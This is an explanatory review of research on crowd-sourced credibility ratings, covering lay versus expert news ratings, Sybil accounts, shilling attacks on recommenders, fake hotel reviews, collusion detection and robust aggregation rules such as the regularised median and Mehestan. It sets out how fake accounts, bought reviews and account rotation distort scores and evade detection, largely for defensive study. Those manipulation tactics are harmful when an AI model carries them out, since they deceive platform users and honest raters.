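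Searching for evidence does seem to help people rate articles. In *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, an earlier version of their study, Resnick and colleagues asked some raters only to read an article and others to look for corroborating evidence first. The average rating from those who only read the article was better than one journalist's rating but worse than the mean of two. When raters did research, a panel of 16 or more did better than the mean of three journalists.

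How answers are counted may matter more than any of this. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) cites Martel and colleagues' reanalysis of both datasets. In both, small crowds matched or outperformed a professional when their answers produced a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Pennycook and Rand co-wrote the 2023 paper and the study by Allen and colleagues, so they are not neutral, but the explanation is plausible.

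Suppose 65% of raters believe a typical accurate article and 55% believe a typical false one. A majority vote, with its cut-off fixed at 50%, would pass both, even though more raters believe the accurate one. A 60% cut-off would separate them. Allen and colleagues chose their cut-off from the data, and the best one was slightly above the midpoint of their accuracy scale.

If this is right, the usefulness of crowd ratings depends on what the platform does with them. A feed can use a graded score directly to show doubtful articles to fewer people, as Allen and colleagues recommend. Labeling an article "false" requires a verdict, and the result of Godel and colleagues is a reason for caution about basing that verdict on crowd ratings.

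### When raters know their answers will count

All of these raters were answering researchers, so they had little reason to misreport their views. The experiment by Epstein and colleagues, described earlier, gave half the participants a reason to do so by telling them that the results would influence Facebook's feed. Ratings from the two parties' supporters moved slightly further apart, but the balanced score was no less accurate.

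The increase in polarisation was statistically significant (p = 0.035), though the researchers had not planned that test in advance. The gap in trust between mainstream and other sites shrank by an estimated 0.02 points, from about 0.74. The uncertainty range for this change runs from a 0.13-point decrease to a 0.08-point increase, so people's ability to tell the sites apart did not collapse, but it may have declined modestly.

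The experiment therefore shows that people do little damage when several hundred of them rate sites that somebody else has chosen and each decides alone how to answer. Epstein and colleagues suggest that most Americans don't care enough about politics to misreport their trust, and that most people dislike lying even when they would gain from it.

The experiment included no organised groups, so it is not evidence about them. Participants were not recruited together, given a common target or allowed to answer from several accounts. Each person rated a random selection of sites, so a group could not have ensured that its members saw a site it favoured.

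Epstein and colleagues judged the crowd's ratings by their correlation with fact-checkers' ratings across 60 sites, which would also have failed to reveal an attack on a single site. If a group had moved one site's rating from one standard deviation below the average to one standard deviation above it, a correlation of 0.87 would have fallen only to about 0.84.

### Invited raters and volunteers

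The favourable results all come from studies in which researchers recruited the raters and chose the items they judged. But on many platforms, people choose what to rate. Rand warned Walsh that such a system is easy to game, and imagined the comedian Trevor Noah urging his viewers every night to vote for the credibility of *The Daily Show*.

Volunteer raters can distort a site's score even when they answer honestly and don't coordinate. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers, of whom 900 would rate it 2 and 100 are fans who would rate it 5. A random sample would give it about 2.3. If 1% of the ordinary readers and 10% of the fans rate it, the site gets nine 2s and ten 5s, and its score is 3.6. Balancing the raters by party would not correct this if the site had equally keen fans in both parties.

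Allen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to systems that present people with particular items, such as Facebook's Community Review. They say it is unclear whether the results apply to Birdwatch (later Community Notes), the Twitter system in which users choose what to rate. However, inviting raters can leave out people with direct knowledge of a story. If an article reported that a town's hospital had closed, a random sample of a national platform's users would probably include nobody from that town, while volunteers might include people who had just driven past the hospital.

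### What source ratings do to sharing

An accurate rating is useful only if it changes what people see or do. Celadin and colleagues showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 1,627 Americans and asked how likely they were to share each one. For half the headlines, some participants also saw a rating of the source, from one to five stars. One group saw ratings from Pennycook and Rand's eight fact-checkers, and another saw ratings from their 970 lay raters.

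On a scale from 0 to 1, people's willingness to share false headlines fell by 0.084 when the headlines had fact-checkers' stars and by 0.042 when they had lay raters' stars. Willingness to share true headlines did not change detectably. People also became less willing to share false headlines without stars, by 0.064 when other headlines had fact-checkers' stars and by 0.035 when others had lay raters' stars, perhaps because those stars reminded them to think about quality.

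The fact-checkers' star ratings may have worked better because people trust experts more, or because the lay ratings gave a weaker signal, with mainstream and fake-news sites less than a point apart. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Labels may also change behavior less than people's stated intentions suggest. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, put source labels into people's own social feeds and search results. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites. The two studies measured different things, since a person may read a story without sharing it. Still, a platform that wants to reduce exposure probably can't rely on stars alone and would also have to use the ratings to rank its feed.

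### Newer studies and other countries

Later research has focused mostly on Community Notes and how readers respond to crowd-written corrections. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 people either expert or crowd-sourced fact-checks on X. Both kinds reduced people's confidence in misinformation. The paper's title describes them as equally effective, but with about 51 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. It also tested only whether people believe a crowd's corrections, not whether the corrections were right.

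Pennycook and Rand, Allen and colleagues, Godel and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues all used American raters. Rand told MIT News that he had no sense of how the results would apply in countries where fake news is a more serious problem. Allen and colleagues caution that the United States has two parties of roughly equal size, so neither can heavily outvote the other. Where one ethnic or religious group forms a large majority, a simple average could give high ratings to falsehoods about a minority. Weighting groups equally would require the platform to decide which groups count, and would give a small group's few raters so much weight that a manipulator would want to pose as one of them.

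## Fake accounts and bought reviews in online reputation systems

The research on news ratings used specially recruited participants, so 1,000 answers probably came from about 1,000 people. That assumption isn't safe on a review site that anyone can join, because one person may hold many accounts. Douceur's 2002 argument about Sybil accounts explains why this is so hard to rule out.

### Why one person can pass for many

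Douceur imagines a network whose members know each other only through messages. He assumes unrealistically favorable conditions, in which every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else. If members can't tell real identities from invented ones under these conditions, they have little chance of doing so on the real internet.

A member can check whether two identities belong to different people by asking a trusted authority, if there is one, by running a test, or by taking the word of other members.

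A test can show that two identities belong to different people only if one person couldn't pass it for both. Douceur considers tests of computing power, storage and communication speed. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so an attacker with 200 times that member's resources can pass it as 200 different members.

Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If members join one at a time, an attacker can pass the test, free up the machine and pass again under a new name, repeatedly. Most sign-up checks on rating sites have this weakness. For example, a person can solve a picture puzzle meant to keep out software in a few seconds, then solve another. Storage tests are a partial exception because the network can keep requesting pieces of the data each identity agreed to hold, but honest members would then have to give up most of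 their disk space.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. Suppose the network admits anyone whom five existing members vouch for. Five colluders can then vouch for any number of invented members, and so can one attacker with the resources of six ordinary members. If honest members also run their tests at different times, an attacker with the resources of just one ordinary member can present a different identity to each group of five. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can create 200 identities this way, each vouched for by five honest members. Systems that let trusted accounts confer trust on others, which a later section covers, face the same problem.

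Douceur considers three conditions too strict for any large system: its members have nearly identical resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers in the whole system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later categorised 90 papers on the subject and found no general solution.

A review platform is in a better position than Douceur's network because the company running it can check identities itself or rely on someone who does. Douceur points out that many systems rely on an outside authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that recognises computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates them, and a change in how addresses work can weaken the system even if the system itself stays the same. Similarly, a site that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies,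 and its protection weakens if numbers become cheaper. The practical question for a platform is therefore how much each additional identity costs.

### When an attack pays

Manipulation with fake accounts is profitable if the number of accounts needed, multiplied by the cost of each, is less than the value of the distortion. If the platform publishes a simple mean, the number needed is

accounts needed = honest raters × (target score − honest mean) / (top rating − target score)

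The news site in the opening case has 950 honest raters. Raising its score from 2 to 2.15 takes 50 fake accounts, and raising it to 3 takes 475. If an account costs $2, the first attack costs $100 and the second $950. That might be too much for a hobby blog, but a hotel could recover it from a few extra bookings. The number of accounts needed is proportional to the number of honest raters, so items with few ratings are the cheapest to distort.

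The way a platform selects raters also affects the cost. If it invited raters at random, as described in the first section, the manipulator would need about 50,000 accounts instead of 50, which would raise the cost of the attack from $100 to $100,000.

Manipulators can reduce their costs by reusing accounts. If an account costs *F* to create and maintain, and submits *r* ratings that each cost *a* to submit, the total cost per rating is *F*/*r* + *a*. If *F* is $2 and *a* is 5 cents, 475 ratings cost about $974 when each account rates one item, but about $119 when each rates ten. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) describe this incentive in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, but they offer it as economic intuition and do not measure it.

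If the platform deletes half of the fake accounts before they affect the score, the manipulator has to buy twice as many for the same effect. The platform can therefore make an attack unprofitable without catching every fake account.

Some defences depend on human effort, such as a questionnaire that takes a few minutes to answer sensibly. If an AI agent can fill it in convincingly, *a* falls to the price of the computing time. AI agents do not lower the cost of requirements that involve spending money, such as a paid hotel booking.

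### What a manipulator needs to know

The formula above assumes that every rating counts equally. In many recommender systems, which predict how much each user will like an item, the weight of a rating depends on who gave it. A *user-based* system finds people whose past ratings resemble yours and predicts that you will like what they liked. An *item-based* system predicts how much you will like an item from your own ratings of items that people rated similarly. In both kinds of system, fake accounts have more influence if their other ratings look normal.

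Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured how much knowledge such manipulation takes. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who gave the highest rating to 22 target films, which ranged from one that nobody had rated to one with 2,654 ratings.

The fake users also rated every other film. In the *random attack*, these ratings varied around the site-wide average, which an outsider can easily estimate. The *average attack* required the manipulator to know each film's average, which many sites publish. The table shows how much each attack raised the target films' predicted ratings on the five-point scale.

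| Fake users | User-based, random attack | User-based, average attack | Item-based, random attack | Item-based, average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

In the user-based system, one fake account for every 300 real users was enough to raise predictions by one point. For comparison, an extra 25 top ratings would have raised a target film's simple mean by an average of 0.62 points, counting only the 21 films that already had ratings. Personalisation therefore made the average attack more effective in the user-based system and less effective in the item-based one.

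The user-based system was so vulnerable because it based each prediction on only 20 similar users. An account that rates every film close to that film's average is somewhat similar to almost everyone, so it can be one of those 20 users for many people.

The effect on recommendations was larger still. In the user-based system, a user's top 40 contained a mean of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11.5 after an average attack with 100 accounts. In the item-based system, the mean stayed below one even after the most successful attack.

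Lam and Riedl also checked whether the site's operators would have noticed the attacks. The usual measure of a recommender's quality is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, and no attack increased it by more than 0.023 points. The damage was concentrated in 22 films out of 3,404, so it hardly affected the average.

The item-based system's resistance did not last. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared attacks by what they require the manipulator to know:

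| Attack | Knowledge required | How the fake accounts rate other items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The site's overall average | At random around that average |
| Average | The average of each item | Close to each item's average |
| Bandwagon | Which items are the most popular | Top ratings for bestsellers, random ratings for the rest |
| Segment | What one group of fans likes | Top ratings for the group's favourites, lowest ratings for the rest |
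| Favourite item | What one particular user likes | Top ratings for that user's favourites |
| Sampling | Complete profiles of real users | Copied from those profiles |

The favourite-item and sampling attacks are mostly of theoretical interest, because outsiders rarely have the detailed information they require. The bandwagon attack needs only a bestseller list, but it works poorly against item-based systems, which the segment attack was designed to target. Someone using a segment attack to promote a children's fantasy novel would create accounts that rate both the novel and the Harry Potter books highly, so that the system treats them as similar items.

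In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues tested the segment attack on horror fans in a smaller MovieLens data set with 943 users. They defined fans as people who had given high ratings to at least three of five well-known films, such as *Psycho* and *Jaws*. About ten fake accounts raised the item-based system's predicted ratings for these fans by about 0.6 points. The average effect across all users was unremarkable, but a manipulator selling a horror film mainly wants to influence the fans.

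Williams and colleagues got better results from a system that first sorts users into overlapping groups, then bases its predictions on group ratings rather than individual ones. Small attacks affected it less, and the effect stopped growing once the number of fake accounts exceeded about 5% of the number of real users.

All of these experiments were simulations on old film ratings, with no operator removing accounts, so the exact shifts may not apply to current platforms. The ratings also measured taste rather than reliability. But any system that gives raters more influence because of how they rated other items has the same weakness. A manipulator can gain that influence by rating normally wherever the outcome doesn't matter to them.

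### Evidence from hotel reviews

Manipulation is harder to measure on a real site because nobody knows which reviews are fake. A hotel with many five-star reviews may have written some of them itself, or it may be very good.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for evidence of fake reviews by comparing reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Expedia accepted reviews only from customers, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor, so a fake review was much cheaper to post there. A hotel's quality is the same on both sites, so quality alone should not make its reviews differ between them.

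The two sites could still differ for innocent reasons, such as TripAdvisor attracting more enthusiastic travellers. The researchers therefore also compared hotels with different incentives to cheat. They argue that independent hotels with single-property owners gain the most from fake reviews, and branded chain hotels with multi-property owners gain the least.

In a hypothetical example, 45% of an independent hotel's TripAdvisor reviews have five stars, compared with 35% of its Expedia reviews. For a chain hotel, the figures are 38% and 34%. The chain hotel's 4-point gap is an estimate of the ordinary difference between the sites. The independent hotel's gap is 10 points, and the method attributes the extra 6 to fake reviews.

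Mayzlin and colleagues found that the hotels with the strongest incentive to cheat had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia. The neighbours of these hotels also had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor than the neighbours of hotels with little incentive. The first result fits hotels promoting themselves, and the second fits hotels suppressing their competitors' ratings.

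The result for neighbours is more convincing than the result for independent hotels, which might get better reviews on TripAdvisor because travellers who like small hotels prefer that site. It is much harder to see why honest guests would give a hotel worse reviews on one site because of who owns the hotel next door.

The comparison can reveal manipulation across many hotels, but it can't identify a particular fake review. The results also suggest that requiring reviewers to be customers deters some manipulation, as the cost condition predicts. This requirement doesn't stop sellers from paying real customers for good reviews. Lam and Riedl mention that some eBay users bought positive feedback from other members. If a seller refunds a customer in exchange for five stars, the rating is false even though the account, the person and the purchase are all genuine.

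### Detecting accounts that act together

Platforms can look for suspicious accounts one at a time. Williams and colleagues compute a total for each account by measuring how far each of its ratings is from the item's average, dividing that distance by the item's number of ratings, and adding up the results. A 5 for an item that averages 3 adds 0.2 to the total if the item has 10 ratings, but only 0.002 if it has 1,000. Accounts with unusual opinions about rarely rated items therefore get high totals, and those items are also the easiest to distort with fake ratings. Honest people with unusual tastes can also get high totals.

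They combined this measure with others and trained a classifier on simulated segment attacks. The classifier performed well on segment attacks that weren't in its training data, but a manipulator could switch to another kind of attack or create more realistic accounts. Williams and colleagues expected manipulators to make their accounts more realistic, and argue that this would still help the platform because such accounts have less influence. The manipulator would need more of them, and a larger attack is easier to notice.

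Other methods look for *lockstep* behaviour, in which the same accounts keep rating the same items, particularly at about the same time. In one simple version, which Guo and colleagues use for comparison, an account gets one point for each item beyond the first that it shares with another account. If six accounts all rate the same eight items, each account gets seven points for each of the other five, for a score of 35.

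In Guo and colleagues' simulation, this measure perfectly separated members of fixed teams from other accounts. But a manipulator with enough accounts can use different ones for each item, so that the same two accounts rarely rate the same item. When the researchers shuffled the accounts this way, the measure did no better than chance.

Honest groups, such as the residents who rated the hospital article, can also have high lockstep scores, so a high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove collusion.

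### Starting from the distorted ratings

Guo and colleagues reverse the usual order by first looking for items whose ratings have changed in an unusual way, regardless of who submitted the ratings. Their method then checks which accounts keep appearing among those ratings.

The first step compares an item's recent ratings with its past ratings. The distance between the two distributions is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. If a fifth of the ratings move from 4 to 5 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.2. Unlike a comparison of means, this distance also detects changes that leave the mean the same, such as two 3s becoming a 1 and a 5.

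Even honest ratings never match an item's history exactly, because any small sample differs from it by chance. If the method simply added up the distances, accounts that rate a lot would look guilty just for being active. It therefore subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce:

evidence = measured distance − distance expected by chance

In a simulation without manipulation, the raw distance averaged 0.045 per period, while the corrected evidence averaged almost exactly zero.

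The second step adds each period's evidence to the score of every account that rated the item during that period, once for each rating it gave. Innocent raters get the same amount per rating as colluders. But they mostly rate undistorted items, where the evidence is about as often negative as positive, so their scores should stay near zero. Colluders' scores grow because they repeatedly rate items when the evidence is positive.

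If colluders and honest raters are equally active, and each account's effect on the distribution is negligible, the expected difference between their scores grows in each period by

*q* × (1 − *p*) × (average evidence during the campaign − average evidence otherwise)

Here *q* is the probability that an account submits a rating in a given period, and *p* is the share of periods in which the campaign runs. If the campaign never stops, *p* = 1 and the difference disappears. Every period is then distorted, and honest raters accumulate as much evidence as colluders do.

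The simulation confirmed this. The measure was AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest account. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.000 when the campaign ran 20% of the time, 0.926 at 80%, 0.742 at 90% and 0.507 when it never stopped. In the last case, the ratings were still visibly distorted, but the method could no longer identify the colluders.

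#### The test on Amazon reviews

Guo and colleagues then planted fake ratings in real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each run used 2,000 products, and the first 120 reviews of each served as its history. In a later block of 30 reviews, the researchers changed six ratings (20%) from below five stars to five and attributed them to invented accounts.

Reusing invented accounts reduces the number an attacker needs, but it also makes them easier to detect. In one experiment, the false ratings stayed the same and only the number submitted by each invented account varied. With one rating per account, the detection method couldn't distinguish invented accounts from real ones (AUC 0.500). The AUC rose to 0.562 with two ratings per account, 0.626 with four, 0.706 with eight and 0.797 with sixteen.

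These figures do not show that the method is better than simpler ones. Just counting each account's ratings gave an AUC of 0.998 with two ratings per account and 1.000 with four or more, because the real accounts in the comparison rarely appeared more than once. A platform couldn't rely on that count, since many honest customers also post many ratings.

The researchers therefore gave each invented account a *matched twin* that had rated the same products at the same times, in a version of the data without the false ratings. Counting ratings cannot distinguish an account from its twin, because both are equally active. With eight ratings per account, the evidence score distinguished them with an AUC of 0.744, so it contains information that activity alone does not. A similar test on electronics gave an AUC of 0.794.

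In another test, the false ratings made opinions more extreme without changing a block's mean, and the AUC rose to 0.909. This shows the advantage of looking at the whole distribution, but the attack is less realistic because most manipulators want to change the mean.

Finding fake accounts is harder for a platform than the twin test suggests, because a platform has no undistorted copy of its data to compare with. When the researchers mixed the invented accounts with about 1.68 million real ones and ranked them by evidence score, an investigator working down the list would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones, compared with 907 if the accounts had been ranked by activity. The evidence score did better among equally active accounts, where the typical invented account ranked above about 93% of the real accounts that had also submitted exactly eight ratings.

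The method is more useful when combined with others. In a mixture of distorted ratings and fixed teams, the evidence score alone had an AUC of 0.624 and a lockstep measure alone had 0.750. Together they reached 0.874, because each found accounts the other missed. The researchers built the mixture to contain both kinds of coordination, so the gain on a real platform might be smaller.

#### When the method fails

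Some small attacks made the ratings look more normal. In a test on products where as many as nine ratings could be changed, changing only three of the 30 ratings gave an AUC of 0.182, meaning the invented accounts looked less suspicious than their twins. The AUC was 0.514 with six changed ratings and 0.838 with nine. Whether an attack makes the ratings look more or less normal depends on whether the false ratings move a product back towards its history or away from it. If a product used to get mostly five stars and has since become worse, a few bought reviews can restore its old distribution. The method would then treat the honest complaints, rather than the bought reviews, as the distortion.

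Ordinary changes in ratings also make manipulation much harder to detect. In later blocks that the researchers had not altered, the average evidence was 0.104 instead of zero, because customers' ratings of a product change over time. The six false ratings raised the measured distance by an average of only 0.076. A platform would therefore have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary shifts that are often at least as large. Guo and colleagues recommend that platforms make no judgment about products whose history is a poor guide, and use the scores only to decide which accounts to investigate.

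Their test also used invented accounts that followed a fixed plan. Real manipulators might adapt to the method, for example by targeting items where the evidence is likely to be negative. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude accounts that rate only once, accounts that take so little to create that manipulators can throw them away, and accounts that the platform can't recognise from one rating to the next.

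Excluding one-off accounts protects some honest raters. The residents who correctly rated the hospital article false would distort the ratings of one article, but their scores would hardly rise if they then went back to rating normally. Fifty colluders who used their accounts only once would also escape detection. Whether they can afford to do that depends on what an account costs, so an identity check that makes accounts more expensive also makes this kind of detection more useful.

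## Averaging rules that limit a coordinated minority

Identity checks and detection methods will miss some colluders, but a platform can still limit the damage by changing how it combines ratings. To do this, it needs some idea of how many ratings might be dishonest, but not which ones.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Let *e* be the contamination fraction. If honest raters give a site an average of 2 and every colluder gives it a 5, the mean is

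2 × (1 − *e*) + 5 × *e* = 2 + 3*e*

With 10% colluders, the mean is 2.3, which is 0.3 too high.

The *median* is the middle rating when all ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. Colluders who rate 5 are at the top of this order, so if they are a minority, the lower half consists entirely of honest ratings. If colluders make up a share *e* of the crowd, this lower half contains a fraction 0.5/(1 − *e*) of the honest ratings. With 10% colluders, the median is therefore at about the 56th percentile of honest ratings instead of the 50th. With 20% colluders it is at the 62.5th percentile, and with a third at the 75th.

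To compute a *trimmed mean*, the platform discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. For example, 90 honest raters might give a site thirty-six 1s, thirty 2s, fifteen 3s, six 4s and three 5s, an average of exactly 2. Ten colluders then add a 5 each.

| Rule | Honest raters only | With ten colluders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 1.83 | 2.13 | 0.29 |
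| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 1.78 | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The median doesn't move because the honest raters' 50th and 56th percentiles are both 2. Trimming 10% barely helps, even though it removes as many 5s as the colluders added. The honest raters' own 4s and 5s, which trimming would have removed if there were no colluders, now stay in the average.

The median's advantage disappears in a larger attack. To raise this site's score to 3, a manipulator would need 45 colluders under the mean and 43 under the median.

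The median is also too coarse for ranking sites with similar ratings. In the opening case, a hundred sites had means between 2 and 2.15. On a five-point scale, most of them might have a median of exactly 2, so the platform could no longer rank them.

### Breakdown points

The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that lets a manipulator push a score to any value. Statisticians usually define it for measurements without an upper limit, where a single extreme value can move a mean anywhere. The mean of *N* good values and one bad one therefore has a breakdown point of 1/(*N* + 1), the worst possible, while the median's is one half. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives both figures and explains that one half is the best possible for any rule in which adding a point to every rating adds a point to the score. This condition excludes rules that ignore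 the ratings, such as giving every site a 3, which can't be manipulated but are useless.

The trimmed mean's breakdown point is the share of values it discards at each end. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) shows why. A manipulator who controls more values than the rule discards at either end can push the result arbitrarily far; otherwise, the honest data bound the result.

These figures are misleading for a five-point scale, where ratings can't be arbitrarily large. If even one honest rater gives a site less than a 5, colluders can raise its median to 5 with just over half the ratings, but no number of them can raise its mean to 5. By a literal reading of the definition, the mean would be the more robust rule.

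The *maximum bias* is more useful to a platform with a bounded scale. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines it as the furthest a given level of contamination can move the result. For the site with an honest mean of 2, the mean's maximum upward bias is 3*e*. The median's maximum bias depends on how the honest ratings are spread out.

Recruiting more raters doesn't remove this bias. When honest errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², the median's squared error is at most of the order of

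σ² × (1/*n* + *e*²)

for *n* ratings and a contamination fraction below one fifth. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), this is the best achievable rate. The first term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the second doesn't. With 10% colluders the two terms are equal at 100 ratings, so a much larger crowd with the same share of colluders is only slightly more accurate. As *e* approaches one half, the bound on the error grows without limit.

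### How five people can flip a median

The median is stable when many honest ratings lie near the middle, but much less stable when opinion divides into two camps, as it often does over partisan news sites.

If 52 honest people rate a site 1 and 48 rate it 5, the median is 1. Suppose five colluders then add 5s. The median stays at 1 after the first three, rises to 3 after the fourth because the two middle ratings are now 1 and 5, and reaches 5 after the fifth. The colluders supplied fewer than 5% of the ratings but moved the median from the bottom of the scale to the top, even though its breakdown point is 50%. The mean rises only from 2.92 to 3.02.

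By the percentile formula, five colluders among 105 raters shift the median from the honest raters' 50th percentile to about their 52.5th. The honest ratings jump from 1 to 5 at the 52nd percentile, so this small shift moves the median from 1 to 5.

In *Robust Sparse Voting* (2024), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues propose a different standard called *Lipschitz resilience*. A rule meets it if removing any one rater's ratings changes each item's score by at most a fixed number *L*, so *F* colluders can move a score by at most *F* × *L*. When raters have different amounts of voting power, the limit is *L* per unit of voting power.

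Neither the mean nor the median is Lipschitz resilient. Allouah and colleagues prove this for the median using an example of two equal camps whose scores are 2*L* apart. One extra voter can move the median from one camp to the other, however large the camps are. Their argument for the mean assumes a scale without limits. On such a scale, if 99 people give an average score of 2, the hundredth can raise the mean to 3 by submitting 102.

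On a five-point scale, one rater can change a mean of *n* ratings by at most 4/*n*. This strongly limits each rater's influence on a well-known site's score, but a colluder who is an article's only rater sets its mean. Allouah and colleagues focus mainly on such items, because a large platform has far more material than honest people can review.

The mean does satisfy a different condition, also named after Lipschitz. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that changing one of *k* values by a point changes their mean by only 1/*k* of a point. This limits the effect of small changes to a rating, but not of an extreme rating.

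### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues' repair is to add a pull towards a neutral score. The ordinary median is the number *z* with the smallest total distance from all the ratings. Their *quadratically regularised median* is the *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of the distances between *z* and each rating

Each rating pulls *z* towards itself with a force of 1, no matter how far away it is. The extra term acts like a spring that pulls *z* back towards zero with a force of *z*/*L*. Unless *z* comes to rest exactly on someone's rating, the forces balance at

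*z* = *L* × (number of ratings above *z* − number of ratings below *z*)

One more rating changes the balance of forces by at most 1, and the spring absorbs that with a movement of at most *L*.

If 3 is the neutral score on the five-point scale, a 5 counts as +2 and a 1 as −2. With *L* set to 0.1, 52 ratings of 1 and 48 of 5 give a *z* of −0.4, or a score of 2.6. Five colluders who rate 5 raise the score to 3.1. This shift of 0.5 is the most that five people can cause, and they can no longer move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

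The plain mean moved even less, because the site already had 100 ratings. The regularised median is most useful for items with few ratings. If one colluder gives a 5 to an article that nobody else has rated, the article's mean and median are both 5, but its regularised median is 3.1. Ten colluders could raise it to 4 and twenty to 5.

The same limits apply to honest raters. An excellent article needs twenty unanimous 5s before its score reaches 5, and with *L* at 0.01 it would need 200. The limits apply per account, not per person, so someone with twenty Sybil accounts has as much influence as twenty people.

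### Comparing raters who use the scale differently

A score also depends on who rated the item. Some people rarely give less than a 4, and others rarely give more than a 2. If everyone rated every item, these habits would affect all items equally. But when each person rates only a few, an item can get a low score because its raters were harsh.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about four sites, but Ana is generous and Ben is harsh. On a ten-point scale, Ana gives sites A, B and C a 4, a 6 and an 8. Ben gives B, C and D a 1, a 2 and a 5. The averages are 4 for A, 3.5 for B, and 5 for both C and D. Site A scores higher than B, although the only person who rated both preferred B. C ties with D, although Ben thought D was much better.

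*Mehestan*, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues designed for this problem, has four steps:

1. **Normalise each rater separately.** Each person's lowest score becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1.
2. **Match the scales.** For each pair of raters, find the items that both rated, and compare the gaps between those items. Ana's normalised gap between B and C is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.25, so Ben's scores need stretching to twice their size relative to Ana's. Each rater's stretching factor is a robust average of the factors that these comparisons suggest.
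3. **Match the starting points.** Ben's scores may still be uniformly lower than Ana's. The algorithm measures the difference on the items they share and shifts each person's scores by a robust average of such differences.
4. **Combine the scores.** Each item's final score is the regularised median of its adjusted ratings.

With ordinary averages in steps 2 and 3, Ana's and Ben's scores change as follows:

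| Site | Original scores (Ana, Ben) | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, none | 0, none | 0, none | −0.19, none |
| B | 6, 1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.38, 0 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| C | 8, 2 | 1, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| D | none, 5 | none, 1 | none, 1.50 | none, 1.69 |

After step 1 the two raters still seem to disagree about C, because it is Ana's highest-rated site but not Ben's. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method can solve this problem by normalising each rater's scores without using the other raters' scores. After step 3 Ana and Ben agree on the two sites they both rated, and the order is A, B, C, D.

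In steps 2 and 3, colluders could distort other people's scales instead of rating the target item. To limit this, Mehestan uses a *Lipschitz-robustified mean* in both steps. It centres a permitted range on the regularised median, moves any value outside that range to its nearest edge, and averages the results. The range widens as more people take part, so one person can distort a small group only slightly, and in a large enough group the result is the ordinary mean.

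Mehestan runs each of these robust operations with a limit of *L*/7, so that their combined effect stays within *L*. In the final step, an item's score therefore moves far from neutral only if many more ratings fall on one side of it than the other. If the overall *L* is 0.1, an item needs 70 more ratings above its score than below it to move one unit from neutral.

Allouah and colleagues also prove that if all raters share the same underlying opinion and differ only in how they use the scale, Mehestan recovers that opinion. The guarantee requires every pair of raters to have at least two items in common to which both gave different scores. It also requires each item to have at least

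(8/*L*) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap between true scores)²

ratings. Ana and Ben's sites have a largest gap five times the smallest. With *L* at 0.1, the formula asks for 2,000 ratings per site, and a limit half as large would double that. Few articles get so many. The requirement that all pairs overlap is also unrealistic for a platform with millions of users.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Mehestan did well in simulations with only 150 voters and 300 items. The simulations gave voters different scales and hid most of their ratings, including half the voters' ratings of the best items and the other half's ratings of the worst. Performance was measured by the correlation between each method's scores and the true ones. The ordinary median failed to recover the true scores. Mehestan succeeded once voters rated enough items, but with very few ratings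 it did worse than simple normalisation followed by a median, because voters had rated too few of the same items.

Setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. With malicious voters, this setting did much better than a version with no limit, whose scale-matching steps they could corrupt. But the malicious voters in this test all submitted the same set of random scores, covering every item. A group that wanted to promote one article would behave differently, and its success would barely affect a correlation across 300 items.

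Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can always recover an opinion that only a majority of active raters share. If they are right, a platform has to choose between reliably following the majority and limiting each rater's influence.

### Tournesol

Tournesol is a volunteer platform that scores YouTube videos by how widely people think they should be recommended. Users see two videos and say which they would recommend more, and by how much. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) describes the system that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. By the 2024 update, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. Each video had appeared in about eleven comparisons on average, so the ratings are very sparse.

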